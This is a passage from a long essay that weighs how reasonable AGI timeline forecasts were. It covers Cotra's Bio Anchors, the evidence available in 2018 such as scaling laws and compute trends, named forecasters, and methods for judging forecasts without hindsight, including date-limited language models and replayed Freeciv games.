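Six years later, Alexander thinks that date was about twenty years too late, but he defends much of the report. Progress since 2020 did come largely from computation, and he thinks the anchors were in a sensible range. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were also close. But she underestimated *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She put it at roughly 30% a year, and Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. When John Crox reran Tom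 Davidson's successor to her model with Epoch AI's figures, the median moved to 2030.

That rerun is some evidence that the structure was sound, because Epoch AI measured the inputs from what happened between 2020 and 2025 and didn't choose them to produce an early date. But the 2030 date only matches what many people now expect, and no outcome has confirmed it.

#### What evidence stood behind the 30%

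Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 68% a year. The paper also cited software for a standard type of optimisation problem, which had halved its solving time every 13 months, a rise of 90% a year. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of covered six fields, and from it a colleague estimated halving times of 13 to 36 months, or rises of 90% to 26% a year.

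Her 30% was near the slow end of the measured range. The later estimate of 200%, a halving every seven or eight months, was so far outside that range that nobody could have reached it by averaging those studies. Alexander explains that later research found that the measured speed varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and researchers had already made most of the easy improvements, while work at the frontier had more room to improve.

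To see roughly how much each part of the error mattered, suppose useful computation has to grow at a constant rate until it has increased a trillionfold, which is about the increase Alexander describes.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Same, but with algorithmic progress at the measured 68% | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Same, but with algorithmic progress at 200% | 8.3 times | 13 |
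| All of Epoch AI's later figures | 10.7 times | 12 |

By this estimate, about four of the ten years of error came from Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than her main source had measured, about five came from relying on that source, whose measured rate was too slow for the purpose, and the remaining year came from computation.

The five years look like bad luck in the evidence, though Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster gains for some language and game-playing systems, which were arguably closer to what Cotra wanted to forecast. The four years came from her own judgement. She reasoned that researchers had worked directly on the narrow tasks in those studies, whereas nobody could yet work directly on reducing the cost of a transformative system, and that such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These are fair arguments for a lower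 figure, but she added that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust in the other direction.

Cotra also wrote that, of her model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her honesty about this is the reason anyone can trace the error, but giving that component the least time counts against her under the standard of proper inquiry. It was plain in 2020 that, because growth compounds, an error in a yearly growth rate does far more damage over thirty years than an error of the same proportion in a starting value. As Alexander recounts, the blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

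More time would have turned up few new studies, since hardly any existed, but it might have led her to use a wide range instead of a single rate. With the single rate, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later judged it overconfident because it treated important and uncertain quantities as fixed numbers. Her evidence supported a late median much better than it supported giving early dates so little probability.

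Another weakness was pointed out only in 2026. To compare machines with brains, Cotra looked at how human inventions compare with natural equivalents, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that the methods of 2020 were worse than the brain by a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passes on an observation by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provide little information about the state of machine learning in a particular year. Anyone could have noticed this in 2020, so it was a flaw in the reasoning, although it may not have changed the forecast date much.

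#### Does only the final answer count?

Three days after Alexander's defence, a user of the forum LessWrong rejected it, arguing that a forecast is good if it comes true. The user judged Cotra's forecast bad and that of her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, much better. On this view, a report's length and care do not make its forecast any better.

A forecast deserves no credit merely for being long and careful. A long chain of calculations can hide that its inputs were guesses, and readers tend to trust it anyway. But judging a single forecast only by its result gives full credit to a lucky guess. That standard also makes the reply's own verdict hard to reach, because Yudkowsky declined to give dates. Martin Randall quotes him as considering "naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He correctly said that Cotra's date was too late,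 but he gave no probability to compare with hers.

Yudkowsky's reasons are also disputed. Alexander understood him to expect a new kind of AI that Cotra's framework could not describe, and thinks none has appeared. According to the LessWrong reply, the systems that emerged around 2024, which improve their answers by spending more computation on each question, are just the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks this change is too small to explain the model's error. If Alexander is right, Yudkowsky reached a good conclusion partly by expecting something that has not happened, and judging forecasts only by their results would not reveal this.

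Cotra also presented her estimates as tentative. When she introduced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate its graphs widely. Holden Karnofsky, in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), called it a tool for informing timelines rather than a complete forecast. These qualifications are a reasonable defence of Cotra, but a weaker one of readers who adopted the 2050s as their own date.

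#### Was the conclusion chosen first?

A more damaging charge is that the date came from social pressure. Critics say an institution that asks for a long report tends to get one whose conclusion doesn't shock it. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer seemed sensible again. The critics mean the ordinary habit of checking a surprising result harder than a comfortable one, not dishonesty.

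Some facts fit the charge that Cotra chose her inputs to get the answer she wanted. A reasonable person could have set many of them differently, and she adjusted the decisive one toward a later date. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events. But so few studies of algorithmic progress were available that she had little freedom to choose a figure anywhere near 200%, whatever answer she wanted. She also published her inputs and let readers change them, which someone rigging the calculation would be unlikely to do.

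Dated drafts would be better evidence than arguments about motives, which can't settle this because the same suspicion fits almost any forecast that people find acceptable. The charge would be strong if early versions gave a date in the 2030s and the inputs were then changed repeatedly, always to give a later date. It would fail if Cotra fixed the inputs before she saw the output. Without such a record, the decision to round down justifies only some suspicion.

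### What well-informed peers concluded

If the evidence had clearly pointed to an early date, well-informed people who examined it should have tended to say so. Their agreement on a late date is some evidence that the available facts supported a late date, while wide disagreement suggests that the facts were consistent with a range of dates.

A poor choice of peers can easily spoil this comparison. A judge in 2026 will be tempted to count the people who turned out to be right as well informed. If 200 people each pick a year at random from the coming century, about ten will land in any given five-year period, and the ten who land in the right one will seem well informed even though they guessed. A judge should therefore choose peers by criteria fixed in advance, such as their publications or their record on earlier questions, and look for reasons that others could have checked.

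Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they borrow from one another. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, called Cotra's report the best thing ever written on the subject and said everyone's timeline should be a variation on her model. If everyone had followed that advice, a hundred similar forecasts would have contained little more information than hers.

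Kokotajlo accepted the framework but not her conclusion. He thought that transformative AI would take substantially less computation than she estimated, and he worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. He has since recalled that his own inputs gave a median of around 2030. He may be misremembering the figure, but the comment records the direction of his disagreement. Two people with the same report thus reached dates some twenty years apart because they disagreed about inputs that neither could measure well. This supports the view that the evidence left a wide range of dates open, and it makes a probability under 10% for early dates harder to defend.

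Nostalgebraist made a more specific criticism. He pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition, and that Cotra admitted to having studied the matter little. A reader could have checked both points in a few minutes. When a critic at the time identifies the input that later turns out to be wrong, the forecaster can hardly claim that nobody could have seen the weakness.

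Even so, this was an aside. Nostalgebraist's main argument was that the model depended on Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, continuing indefinitely, and that dependence has mattered little so far. Of the many objections critics raised to Bio Anchors, the one that proved correct stands out only because we now know where the error was. A fair count would also include the objections to inputs that proved accurate and those that argued for a later date.

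Yudkowsky also made an argument that didn't depend on later data. He reasoned that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would keep looking for other methods and might well find them first. Suppose existing methods have a 30% chance of producing AGI by 2040, and new ones have an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), so the median falls before 2040 even though neither route is likely to work by then. Cotra had made some allowance for breakthroughs, though it is debatable whether this was large enough. But anyone could have applied this reasoning in 2018, and a forecaster who estimated a date for one route and reported it as the date for AGI made an error that bad luck doesn't explain.

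### Judges who don't know the outcome

Peers from the time had no hindsight, but their reputations, employers and friendships may have biased them. Another option is to give the old evidence to new judges who don't know what happened, because telling people to ignore an outcome they already know does little good.

People who don't know the outcome are almost impossible to find for AGI, but they are common for narrower milestones. For example, few people could say in which year a program first transcribed accented speech as well as a person does. A panel of engineers from other fields could therefore read the papers available in 2018 and estimate the chance that this would happen by 2022. If their estimates were close to the original researchers', that would suggest the evidence supported the researchers' forecasts. If the panel consistently expected faster progress, the researchers probably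 misread the evidence.

Whoever prepares the evidence file knows the outcome, though, and can reveal it by what they include. In Fischhoff's experiments, the outcome people had been told changed which facts they thought important. If a file on the AI of 2018 opens with the Transformer, the panel can infer a good deal about what came later. A mechanical rule is safer, such as including every paper from certain conferences and the papers most cited by the end of that year.

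Language models offer another way to get judges who don't know what happened later. A model trained only on text written before 2019 could assess the evidence for AGI as it stood then, along with thousands of other questions. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 2018 is no substitute, because what it learned from later text can still influence its answer.

Even a date-limited model may pick up later knowledge by accident, a problem known as *leakage*. Web pages often keep their original date after their text is updated. Developers also usually train a model again to answer questions, using examples that may come from people or other models that know about the 2020s. If the model can search an archive, the search engine may rank documents by how important they later became. The question can also reveal later knowledge, for example by mentioning ChatGPT, which nobody in 2018 would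 have asked about.

One way to check for leakage is to ask the model about later events that nobody could have predicted in detail. A model with no knowledge past 2018 should rate a severe worldwide pandemic about as unlikely in 2020 as in any other year. A much higher probability for 2020 would reveal a leak. It would be reassuring if the model passed this test, but that wouldn't rule out leaks about AI, so the check should also include surprising AI results and predictions that never came true.

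Even if the model is clean, its estimates could still be poor. It learns from what people wrote, so if most researchers in 2018 wrote that AGI was decades away, it may simply repeat that common belief, which surveys have already recorded. Developers could leave predictions about AGI out of the training text and see whether the model reaches a similar date from the technical results alone. They could also test it on other technologies, including ones that stalled after 2018. A model that was well calibrated in those fields would deserve some trust, though present forecasting systems do well in most fields and still underestimate AI.

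#### Replaying the world in a game

None of these judges can observe how probable fast progress was, because history happened only once. Researchers can replay a strategy game, however, and Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free game similar to *Civilization* in which players build rival societies over centuries. Researchers can load a saved game, play it forward many times and see the range of outcomes. They can also change one thing in the saved game and measure the effect.

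The institute exists to test AI forecasters on cause and effect, which ordinary forecasting questions don't separate from correlation. For example, if spending on AI rises, AI will probably advance faster, partly because money buys computers and partly because spending tends to rise when AI is already advancing fast. Only the first effect matters for working out what would have happened without the money. In a saved game, researchers can take away a player's gold, leave everything else as it was, and compare the results. AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the institute tested them about a year ago on conditional questions (what will happen *if* something else does), they did significantly worse.

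The same method could show whether a forecaster was unlucky. Suppose a forecaster gives one society a 12% chance of reaching space by a certain turn, and it does. If researchers replay the game 1,000 times from the moment of the forecast and the society succeeds in about 120 of them, the forecaster had the right probability and was unlucky. If it succeeds in 600, 12% was too low. Researchers could also ask people who know how the original game ended to estimate the society's chance of success, then measure their hindsight bias by comparing their estimates with the replay results, which provide a correct answer that is usually unavailable.

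A forecaster whose 12% was wrong might still have been reasonable. Players in *Freeciv* see only part of the map, and a society that looks backward from across the sea may have a thriving capital that nobody has visited. Replaying one saved game repeatedly shows how likely the outcome was given everything on the map. To find out what the forecaster's evidence supported, researchers would have to collect many games that looked the same to her and count how often the society reached space.

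## The 2018 forecasts judged on the evidence of 2018

A judge who wants to avoid hindsight has to use only documents available by 31 December 2018. Hindsight can still bias the choice of documents, because serious papers that led nowhere are easy to forget. How many people could have known of a document therefore matters as much as its claims.

### Reasons to expect a long wait

AI researchers had a poor record of predicting their field's future. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. People had been making that guess for decades, and anyone who predicted in 2018 that AGI would arrive by 2040 was repeating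 it. Most machine learning researchers had probably not read the review, but the field's history of broken promises was well known.

This record is a reason to distrust both early and late dates. If experts can't predict when AGI will arrive, a forecast of 2061 deserves little more trust than a forecast of 2029, and the sensible response is to spread the probability over a wide range of years.

Laplace's rule of succession, which is about two centuries old, gives a rough idea of how widely a 2018 forecast should have spread its probability. The rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have happened and didn't. AI became a field of research in 1956, so by 2018 it had gone 62 years without producing AGI. The rule puts the chance of AGI within the next *n* years at *n* ÷ (*n* + 63), which is 14% for ten years and reaches 50% in 2081. But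 it assumes that the field's founders had an even chance of succeeding in their first year, which is far too generous. If their chance was one in 100, the formula becomes *n* ÷ (*n* + 161), and the chance within ten years falls to 6%. In both cases, the long record of failure puts the median many decades away but still leaves at least several percent for the next decade.

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus added technical reasons for doubt. Most of the recent progress in AI had come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Marcus argued that deep learning needed enormous amounts of data, handled unfamiliar situations badly and would have to be combined with other methods.

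The same month brought a small test of optimism. Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, had published a set of predictions for 2017 with a probability for each, and *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) reports how they did. Of the eleven he scored, seven came true. The four failures all overestimated progress:

| Prediction for the end of 2017 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI plays the exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge* far better than people | 70% |
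| A really impressive result in transfer learning (applying what a system learned on one task to another) | 70% |
| AI essentially solves speech recognition | 60% |
| A program using deep learning finishes in the top three of a *StarCraft* contest | 60% |

On *Montezuma's Revenge* and speech, Brundage decided that he had deferred too much to a few experts who were bullish about AI. On transfer learning he had mistaken a fashionable research topic for one about to yield results. His Brier score was 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. (The formula he printed includes a side prediction that he had said he was leaving out. Without it the score is 0.21.)

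This is only a limited reason to discount enthusiastic insiders. His eleven probabilities add up to 7.75, so seven successes is close to what he should have expected. As he pointed out, some of his predictions set only a minimum, so they could not have turned out too low. The predictions also covered only the year ahead.

Brundage's best predictions came from extending trend lines. In January 2017 he used AI systems' past scores on several dozen Atari games to predict that the best median score would reach 300–500% of a professional tester's. The Ape-X system reached 434%, but it used far more computation than its predecessors. The best result with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, so the trend held because researchers had used more computing power. Few people would have read about the role of computing power on a personal blog, but anyone who followed Atari research could have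 noticed it.

### Reasons to expect a short one

A month before Brundage's review, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu had measured how much neural networks improve with more data and larger models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they trained networks on increasingly large portions of the same data, searched for the best network size at each step, and tested the results on examples the networks had not seen. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time, spread over many chips.

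In all four domains the error followed a power law, ε = α*m*<sup>β</sup>, where *m* is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. So each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion, and halving the error requires 2<sup>1/|β|</sup> times as much data.

| Task | Measured β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
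| Classifying images | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word of a text | −0.0656 | 39,000 times as much |

Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the error without changing β. They wrote that finding new designs often depends on "unreliable epiphany", while developers have more control over collecting data and adding computation. If they were right, AI could keep improving at a predictable rate even if nobody found a better design.

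The last row of the table supports the other side. The gains were smallest in language, the task closest to general intelligence. Ten times as much text reduced the error by only 14%, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate. They also expected every curve to flatten eventually, though none of their real tasks had reached that point. Above all, they measured prediction error, and nobody knew what a given reduction in error would enable a system to do. Their measurements did not show that modest improvements in predicting text would bring large improvements in ability, as they later did.

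Anyone could download the paper, and within weeks Brundage had cited it and thought of using it for forecasts. But it was one of thousands of machine learning papers that year, so a conscientious researcher in another specialty could easily have missed it.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published on 16 May, was hard to miss for anyone who followed AI news. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, estimated how much computation had gone into well-known AI systems since 2012. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months (OpenAI later changed this to 3.4) and had grown more than 300,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), dated the next day, quotes OpenAI's comparison with Moore's Law, which would have given 12-fold growth.

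OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending had plenty of room to grow. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop, and urged people to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". But it conceded that past growth couldn't show how long the trend would last or what would happen while it did. The estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and OpenAI had chosen the systems because they used a lot of computation for their time.

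The trade press reported the finding at once, for example in Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018). That summer Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed OpenAI's graph to everyone who completed their survey at three AI conferences. By the end of the year, a forecaster who had inquired properly would have known about the finding.

In October 2018, Google released BERT, a Transformer trained on a large body of text, which set records on many language tests. OpenAI's GPT-2, whose fluent paragraphs surprised many people, came out in February 2019, so it wasn't evidence that forecasters had in 2018.

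### How long anyone could pay for the compute trend

The obvious objection to extending OpenAI's trend line was its cost. In July, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* when the money would run out. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program and the largest experiment so far, at about $10 million. Computation per experiment was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

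| Who pays | Most they might spend on one experiment | How long the trend could last |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 3.5–4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as on the Manhattan Project | 5–6 years |
| The US government, if new chips made computing 1,000 times cheaper than expected | $200 billion | 8–10 years |

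(An error in converting growth rates makes these periods 7–9% too long, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a US House committee that he expected the trend to last another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

Carey's other finding supported early dates. If the trend lasted even 3.5 more years, it would pass the amount of computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, a milestone that might matter for AGI. On the median estimate of the brain's processing, this was about 3,500 times what AlphaGo Zero had used. An AI with that much computation and a learning method as efficient as the brain's should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can.

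But the highest estimate of the brain's processing was more than 100 billion times the lowest. By the lowest estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times the computation a brain performs during childhood, and it could only play Go. By the highest, the money would run out long before anyone reached the milestone. Carey's reasoning depended mostly on the assumption of a learning method as efficient as the brain's, and he had no evidence about when anyone would find one. He guessed that AGI was probably easier than simulating the whole evolution of the brain, which was decades away, but could not tell whether it was easier or harder than his other milestones.

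He also suggested a quick check. The trend had taken about six years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero. Anyone who thought the gap between AlphaGo Zero and AGI was larger than the gap between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero should therefore expect AGI to take more than six years. This is a reason to doubt AGI before 2024, but it doesn't help decide whether to expect it in 2030 or 2060.

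In December, Garfinkel (2018) reversed OpenAI's argument in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. (The surviving text includes slight revisions from February 2019.) He argued that if computation had grown much faster than people thought, each unit had produced less progress than they thought. And if the growth was about to become unaffordable, progress would soon slow, with AI still well short of where people hoped. He pointed out that in other sciences, people treat fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady.

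Garfinkel also argued that an optimist would have to show how much computation AGI needs, that somebody could afford that much before growth stalled, and that having it would be nearly enough to build a system with broad human abilities. He thought it very difficult to make all three claims convincing at once. He thought OpenAI's data might mean reaching the necessary computation in five years instead of ten, but was little evidence that reaching it would produce AGI.

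Garfinkel was right that a fast-growing input is not the same as fast progress. But his argument was about whether the new data should make anyone expect AGI sooner, and it gave no independent reason to expect AGI in 2060. Together, his post and Carey's suggest that a reasonable timeline would give AGI a higher chance of arriving in each year while computation is growing fast, up to about 2028, and a lower chance once that growth becomes unaffordable. If someone gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2028, and a 2% chance in each later year if it still hadn't arrived, their median would be 2054. Someone who took the compute trend seriously could therefore still have a long timeline, but only one that included a substantial chance of AGI arriving early.

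The ceiling on spending turned out to be higher than Carey assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI computing. That total covers the whole industry, whereas Carey's $20 billion was for one experiment, but companies have clearly been willing to spend far more than their 2018 research budgets.

The experts in the 2018 survey do not seem to have done Carey's calculation. After they gave their dates for AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked them how likely OpenAI's trend was to continue, and their pooled answer was a better than 75% chance that it would last ten years. Ten more years of doubling every 3.5 months would have multiplied the computation about 20 billion times. Even if computing had become ten times cheaper every four years, a single experiment would then have cost over $600 trillion,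 several times what the whole world produces in a year. Respondents may have meant only that computation would keep growing quickly. Even so, they expected much more of it, and about half thought that unlimited computing would at least double the pace of AI research. Yet their median date for AI doing 99% of paid tasks was still fifty years away.

### The named forecasters

The best-known sceptic to publish dates was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had founded several robot companies. His *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on 1 January 2018, began from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Brooks reprints the original dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expected no AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive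 as a dog before 2048, and no robot that understood its own existence, or understood people as well as a six-year-old does, before 2050.

Brooks had decades of experience getting robots to work outside laboratories, and his opening observation is a good reason to expect slow adoption but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in what AI can do. A technology could become feasible next year and still take thirty years to spread, and the survey questions were about feasibility.

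Brooks made a more relevant argument in 2019, just after the cut-off, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He argued that an AGI would surely be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, thought driverless cars would come onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away. The logic is sound if AGI includes driving, but a reader quoted interviews in which Urmson had predicted small-scale driverless services within five years and 30 to 50 years for the cars to phase in. Brooks replied that Urmson meant full autonomy on any road was decades away. If the reader was right, Brooks had again treated an estimate of when a technology would be widely used as an estimate of when it would be possible.

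Technology writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI between February and August 2018 for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), and asked each for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Eighteen gave a date, but only two let him print their names beside their guesses. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor working at Google, said 2029, and Brooks said 2200. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported both dates that November and quoted Brooks calling Kurzweil's "nonsense". According to Brooks, the average of the 18 guesses was 2099. Leaving out his own would lower it only to 2093. The earliest guesses after Kurzweil's were 2036 and 2038, so an early date was unusual in this group but not unique to him.

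Short timelines were less unusual elsewhere. Brooks cites a press report that 37% of survey respondents at a 2018 conference on human-level AI expected it in five to ten years. People who attend such a conference are more likely than others to think the subject urgent, so the survey is weak evidence about the whole field. Still, it shows that a researcher who asked around could have met informed people who expected AGI in the 2020s.

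Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had given such a date in 2009. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he predicted 2028, based on progress in neuroscience and AI and on what remained to be done, and stood by it in 2012. The same list includes Marcus Hutter, who in 2012 expected human-level AI not much later than the 2030s. He extrapolated the growth of computing hardware and believed that software would not lag far behind.

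#### Better reasons or a fortunate guess?

Legg and Hutter made their predictions years before the evidence from Baidu and OpenAI appeared, so they can't have relied on it. By 2018 that evidence gave them grounds for keeping their dates, but it doesn't show that they had good grounds at the start.

With hindsight, the people who extrapolated hardware identified a main cause of the progress that followed. This was more than luck, because they stated the cause in advance and others could check it. Their dates were less well supported. A date based on hardware depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI requires, and those estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 billion. The same argument with a different but equally respectable estimate of the brain's computation could have given 2060. The date also depends on software keeping up, and in 2018 a system that had passed the lowest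 estimate of the requirement could still only play Go.

The early forecasters therefore had better reasons for expecting fast progress than for naming 2028 or 2029. Similarly, the late forecasters had good reasons to doubt that AGI was close, but little reason to choose 2061 or 2099 over 2045. Neither side had strong enough evidence in 2018 to dismiss the other.

### How the three kinds of long timeline fare

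A forecast can be reasonable given what the forecaster knew, what they would have learned by inquiring properly, or everything anyone knew at the time. Some of the three kinds of long timeline were more reasonable than others.

| Belief in 2018 | Forecaster's own evidence | Proper inquiry | Everything anyone knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably come mid-century or later, but may well come early | Reasonable | Reasonable, if the early chance was about 10% or more | Probably reasonable, with a higher early chance |
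| AGI will certainly not come soon | Unreasonable, unless "0%" was rounding | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |
| AGI needs new ideas, so it is decades away | Reasonable for many specialists | "Needs new ideas" reasonable, "decades away" weak | "Decades away" weaker still |

#### A late median with a serious early chance

Several kinds of evidence supported long AGI timelines in 2018. The field had failed to build AGI for 62 years, insiders' forecasts for the previous year had been too optimistic, language models improved slowly with more data, and the money for larger experiments looked likely to run out in the 2020s. The pooled forecast from 2016 gave a 10% chance within nine years and a median of 2061, which is close to what the field's age alone suggests.

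The main criticism of the pooled forecast is that it averages guesses from respondents who had never studied the question. The survey's figures only partly support this. Grace and colleagues found that a third of respondents had given little thought to when HLMI would arrive, 28% had given it a moderate amount, and 39% had given it a lot or a great deal. But respondents could have thought about the question without studying it. Their seniority and number of citations did not predict their dates, so knowing more about machine learning apparently didn't lead people toward any particular answer. The answers also shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded, which is hard to explain if the dates rested on evidence.

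The charge of guessing is a good one against many of the respondents, and against anyone who treated 2061 as a finding. It is much weaker against the forecast itself, because even a guess can match the evidence. Anyone who rejects the forecast has to show that the evidence pointed elsewhere. Respondents who knew they hadn't studied the question were right to spread their probability widely.

Proper inquiry would have changed the early part of this timeline more than its median. Suppose a reader of Carey's post gave a 50% chance that experiments would reach the computation AGI needs before the money ran out, and a 25% chance that, if they did, somebody would find a good enough method within a few years. The chance of AGI by about 2030 would then be 12.5%. Other readers could have defended figures from perhaps 3% to 25%. Those who thought AI progress was already speeding up would have been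 toward the top of that range. In the 2016 survey, 67% of the researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

People with a late median could still expect a lot to happen soon. The median respondent in 2018 believed that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and would be able to do 60% within ten years. These respondents expected to spend most of the fifty-year wait on the hardest tasks.

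The widest standard also includes what companies knew but had not published. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, so it presumably had encouraging results by the end of 2018, which would justify a higher probability of early AGI. It may also have had discouraging results that remain unpublished. Neither kind of result would probably have moved a well-informed median forecast from 2060 to 2030, because outsiders' main doubts were about money and whether better language models would lead to general intelligence, and GPT-2 didn't resolve those doubts.

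#### Confident denial

People who said in 2018 that AGI was more than ten years away had a respectable argument. Anyone who said the same between 1956 and 2008 had been right. A specialist could also judge that the systems of 2018, which learned one game or one task at a time, were too far from AGI to reach it in a decade. Even Brundage, who considered himself bullish, called his 95% forecast that human-level AI would not arrive in 2017 a freebie.

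These reasons support a low probability, but they don't show how low it should be. The formula based on the field's age gives a 0.5% chance within ten years only if the founders had about a one in 1,900 chance of succeeding in their first year. In one version of the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 0.01% chance within twenty years. For the formula to give that result, the founders' first-year chance would have to have been one in 200,000. Full automation is harder to achieve than AGI, which justifies some of the difference. Only very good evidence could justify the rest, and the specialists' judgement of how far the field had to go was not that good. In 2016 AlphaGo beat a champion at Go about a decade before many of them had expected it.

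Denying that AGI was possible within twenty years was unreasonable whether we judge respondents by what they knew, what they could have read, or what companies knew privately. Respondents who had barely thought about HLMI knew that they hadn't, and ignorance is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities. Reading what was available in 2018 would have made the denial harder to maintain, and no company had secret proof that AGI was impossible within twenty years. The only good defence is that "0%" was a rounded answer.

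Brooks is a harder case because he gave reasons and published dates that others could check. But by saying "no earlier than 2030" for mouse-level AI and 2050 for a six-year-old's understanding, he allowed no chance that either would come sooner. His experience supported long timelines much better than it supported ruling out earlier dates.

#### New ideas, and therefore decades

The claim that existing methods would not be enough was reasonable in 2018 by any standard. Critics said deep learning lacked abilities such as transfer learning and exploration, and Brundage had been too hopeful about both. Ford described most of his interviewees as agnostic about deep learning, or even critical of it, and said they would probably argue that further progress needed ideas from other parts of AI. The Baidu results were the best evidence against this view, because they suggested that AI could improve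 without new ideas. But they measured errors on four narrow tasks, and a critic could accept them all and still doubt that such improvements would lead to AGI. People still disagree in 2026 about whether the progress since 2018 required a new kind of AI.

The step from needing new ideas to needing decades was much less secure. Its defenders could point to neural networks, which date back to at least the 1950s but had their breakthrough only in 2012. Yet Ford himself attributes that delay to a lack of computing power and data. If a lack of computation had held back old ideas, and computation was now growing tenfold a year, the next wait could be far shorter. New ideas were not obviously scarce either. The Transformer came about three years after attention was first used in translation, and BERT came little more than a year after that.

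Whether a long forecast was reasonable depends on whether we judge it by what the forecaster knew or by what she should have found out. A specialist whose own problem had resisted every method for twenty years had a fair reason to think that ideas come slowly, if that was most of what she knew. If she had inquired properly, she would have found OpenAI's compute figures, which the press had covered and conference organisers' guests had seen on a survey form. She would then have needed a reason to think that the next ideas would take as long as the last. If she was publishing an argument about how far existing methods could go, she should also have looked for measurements of that, which would have led her to the Baidu paper. It was therefore reasonable for a roboticist to tell a survey in 2018 that AGI was decades away because it needed new ideas, but a commentator who published the same claim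 with the same confidence left out evidence that readers were entitled to hear about.
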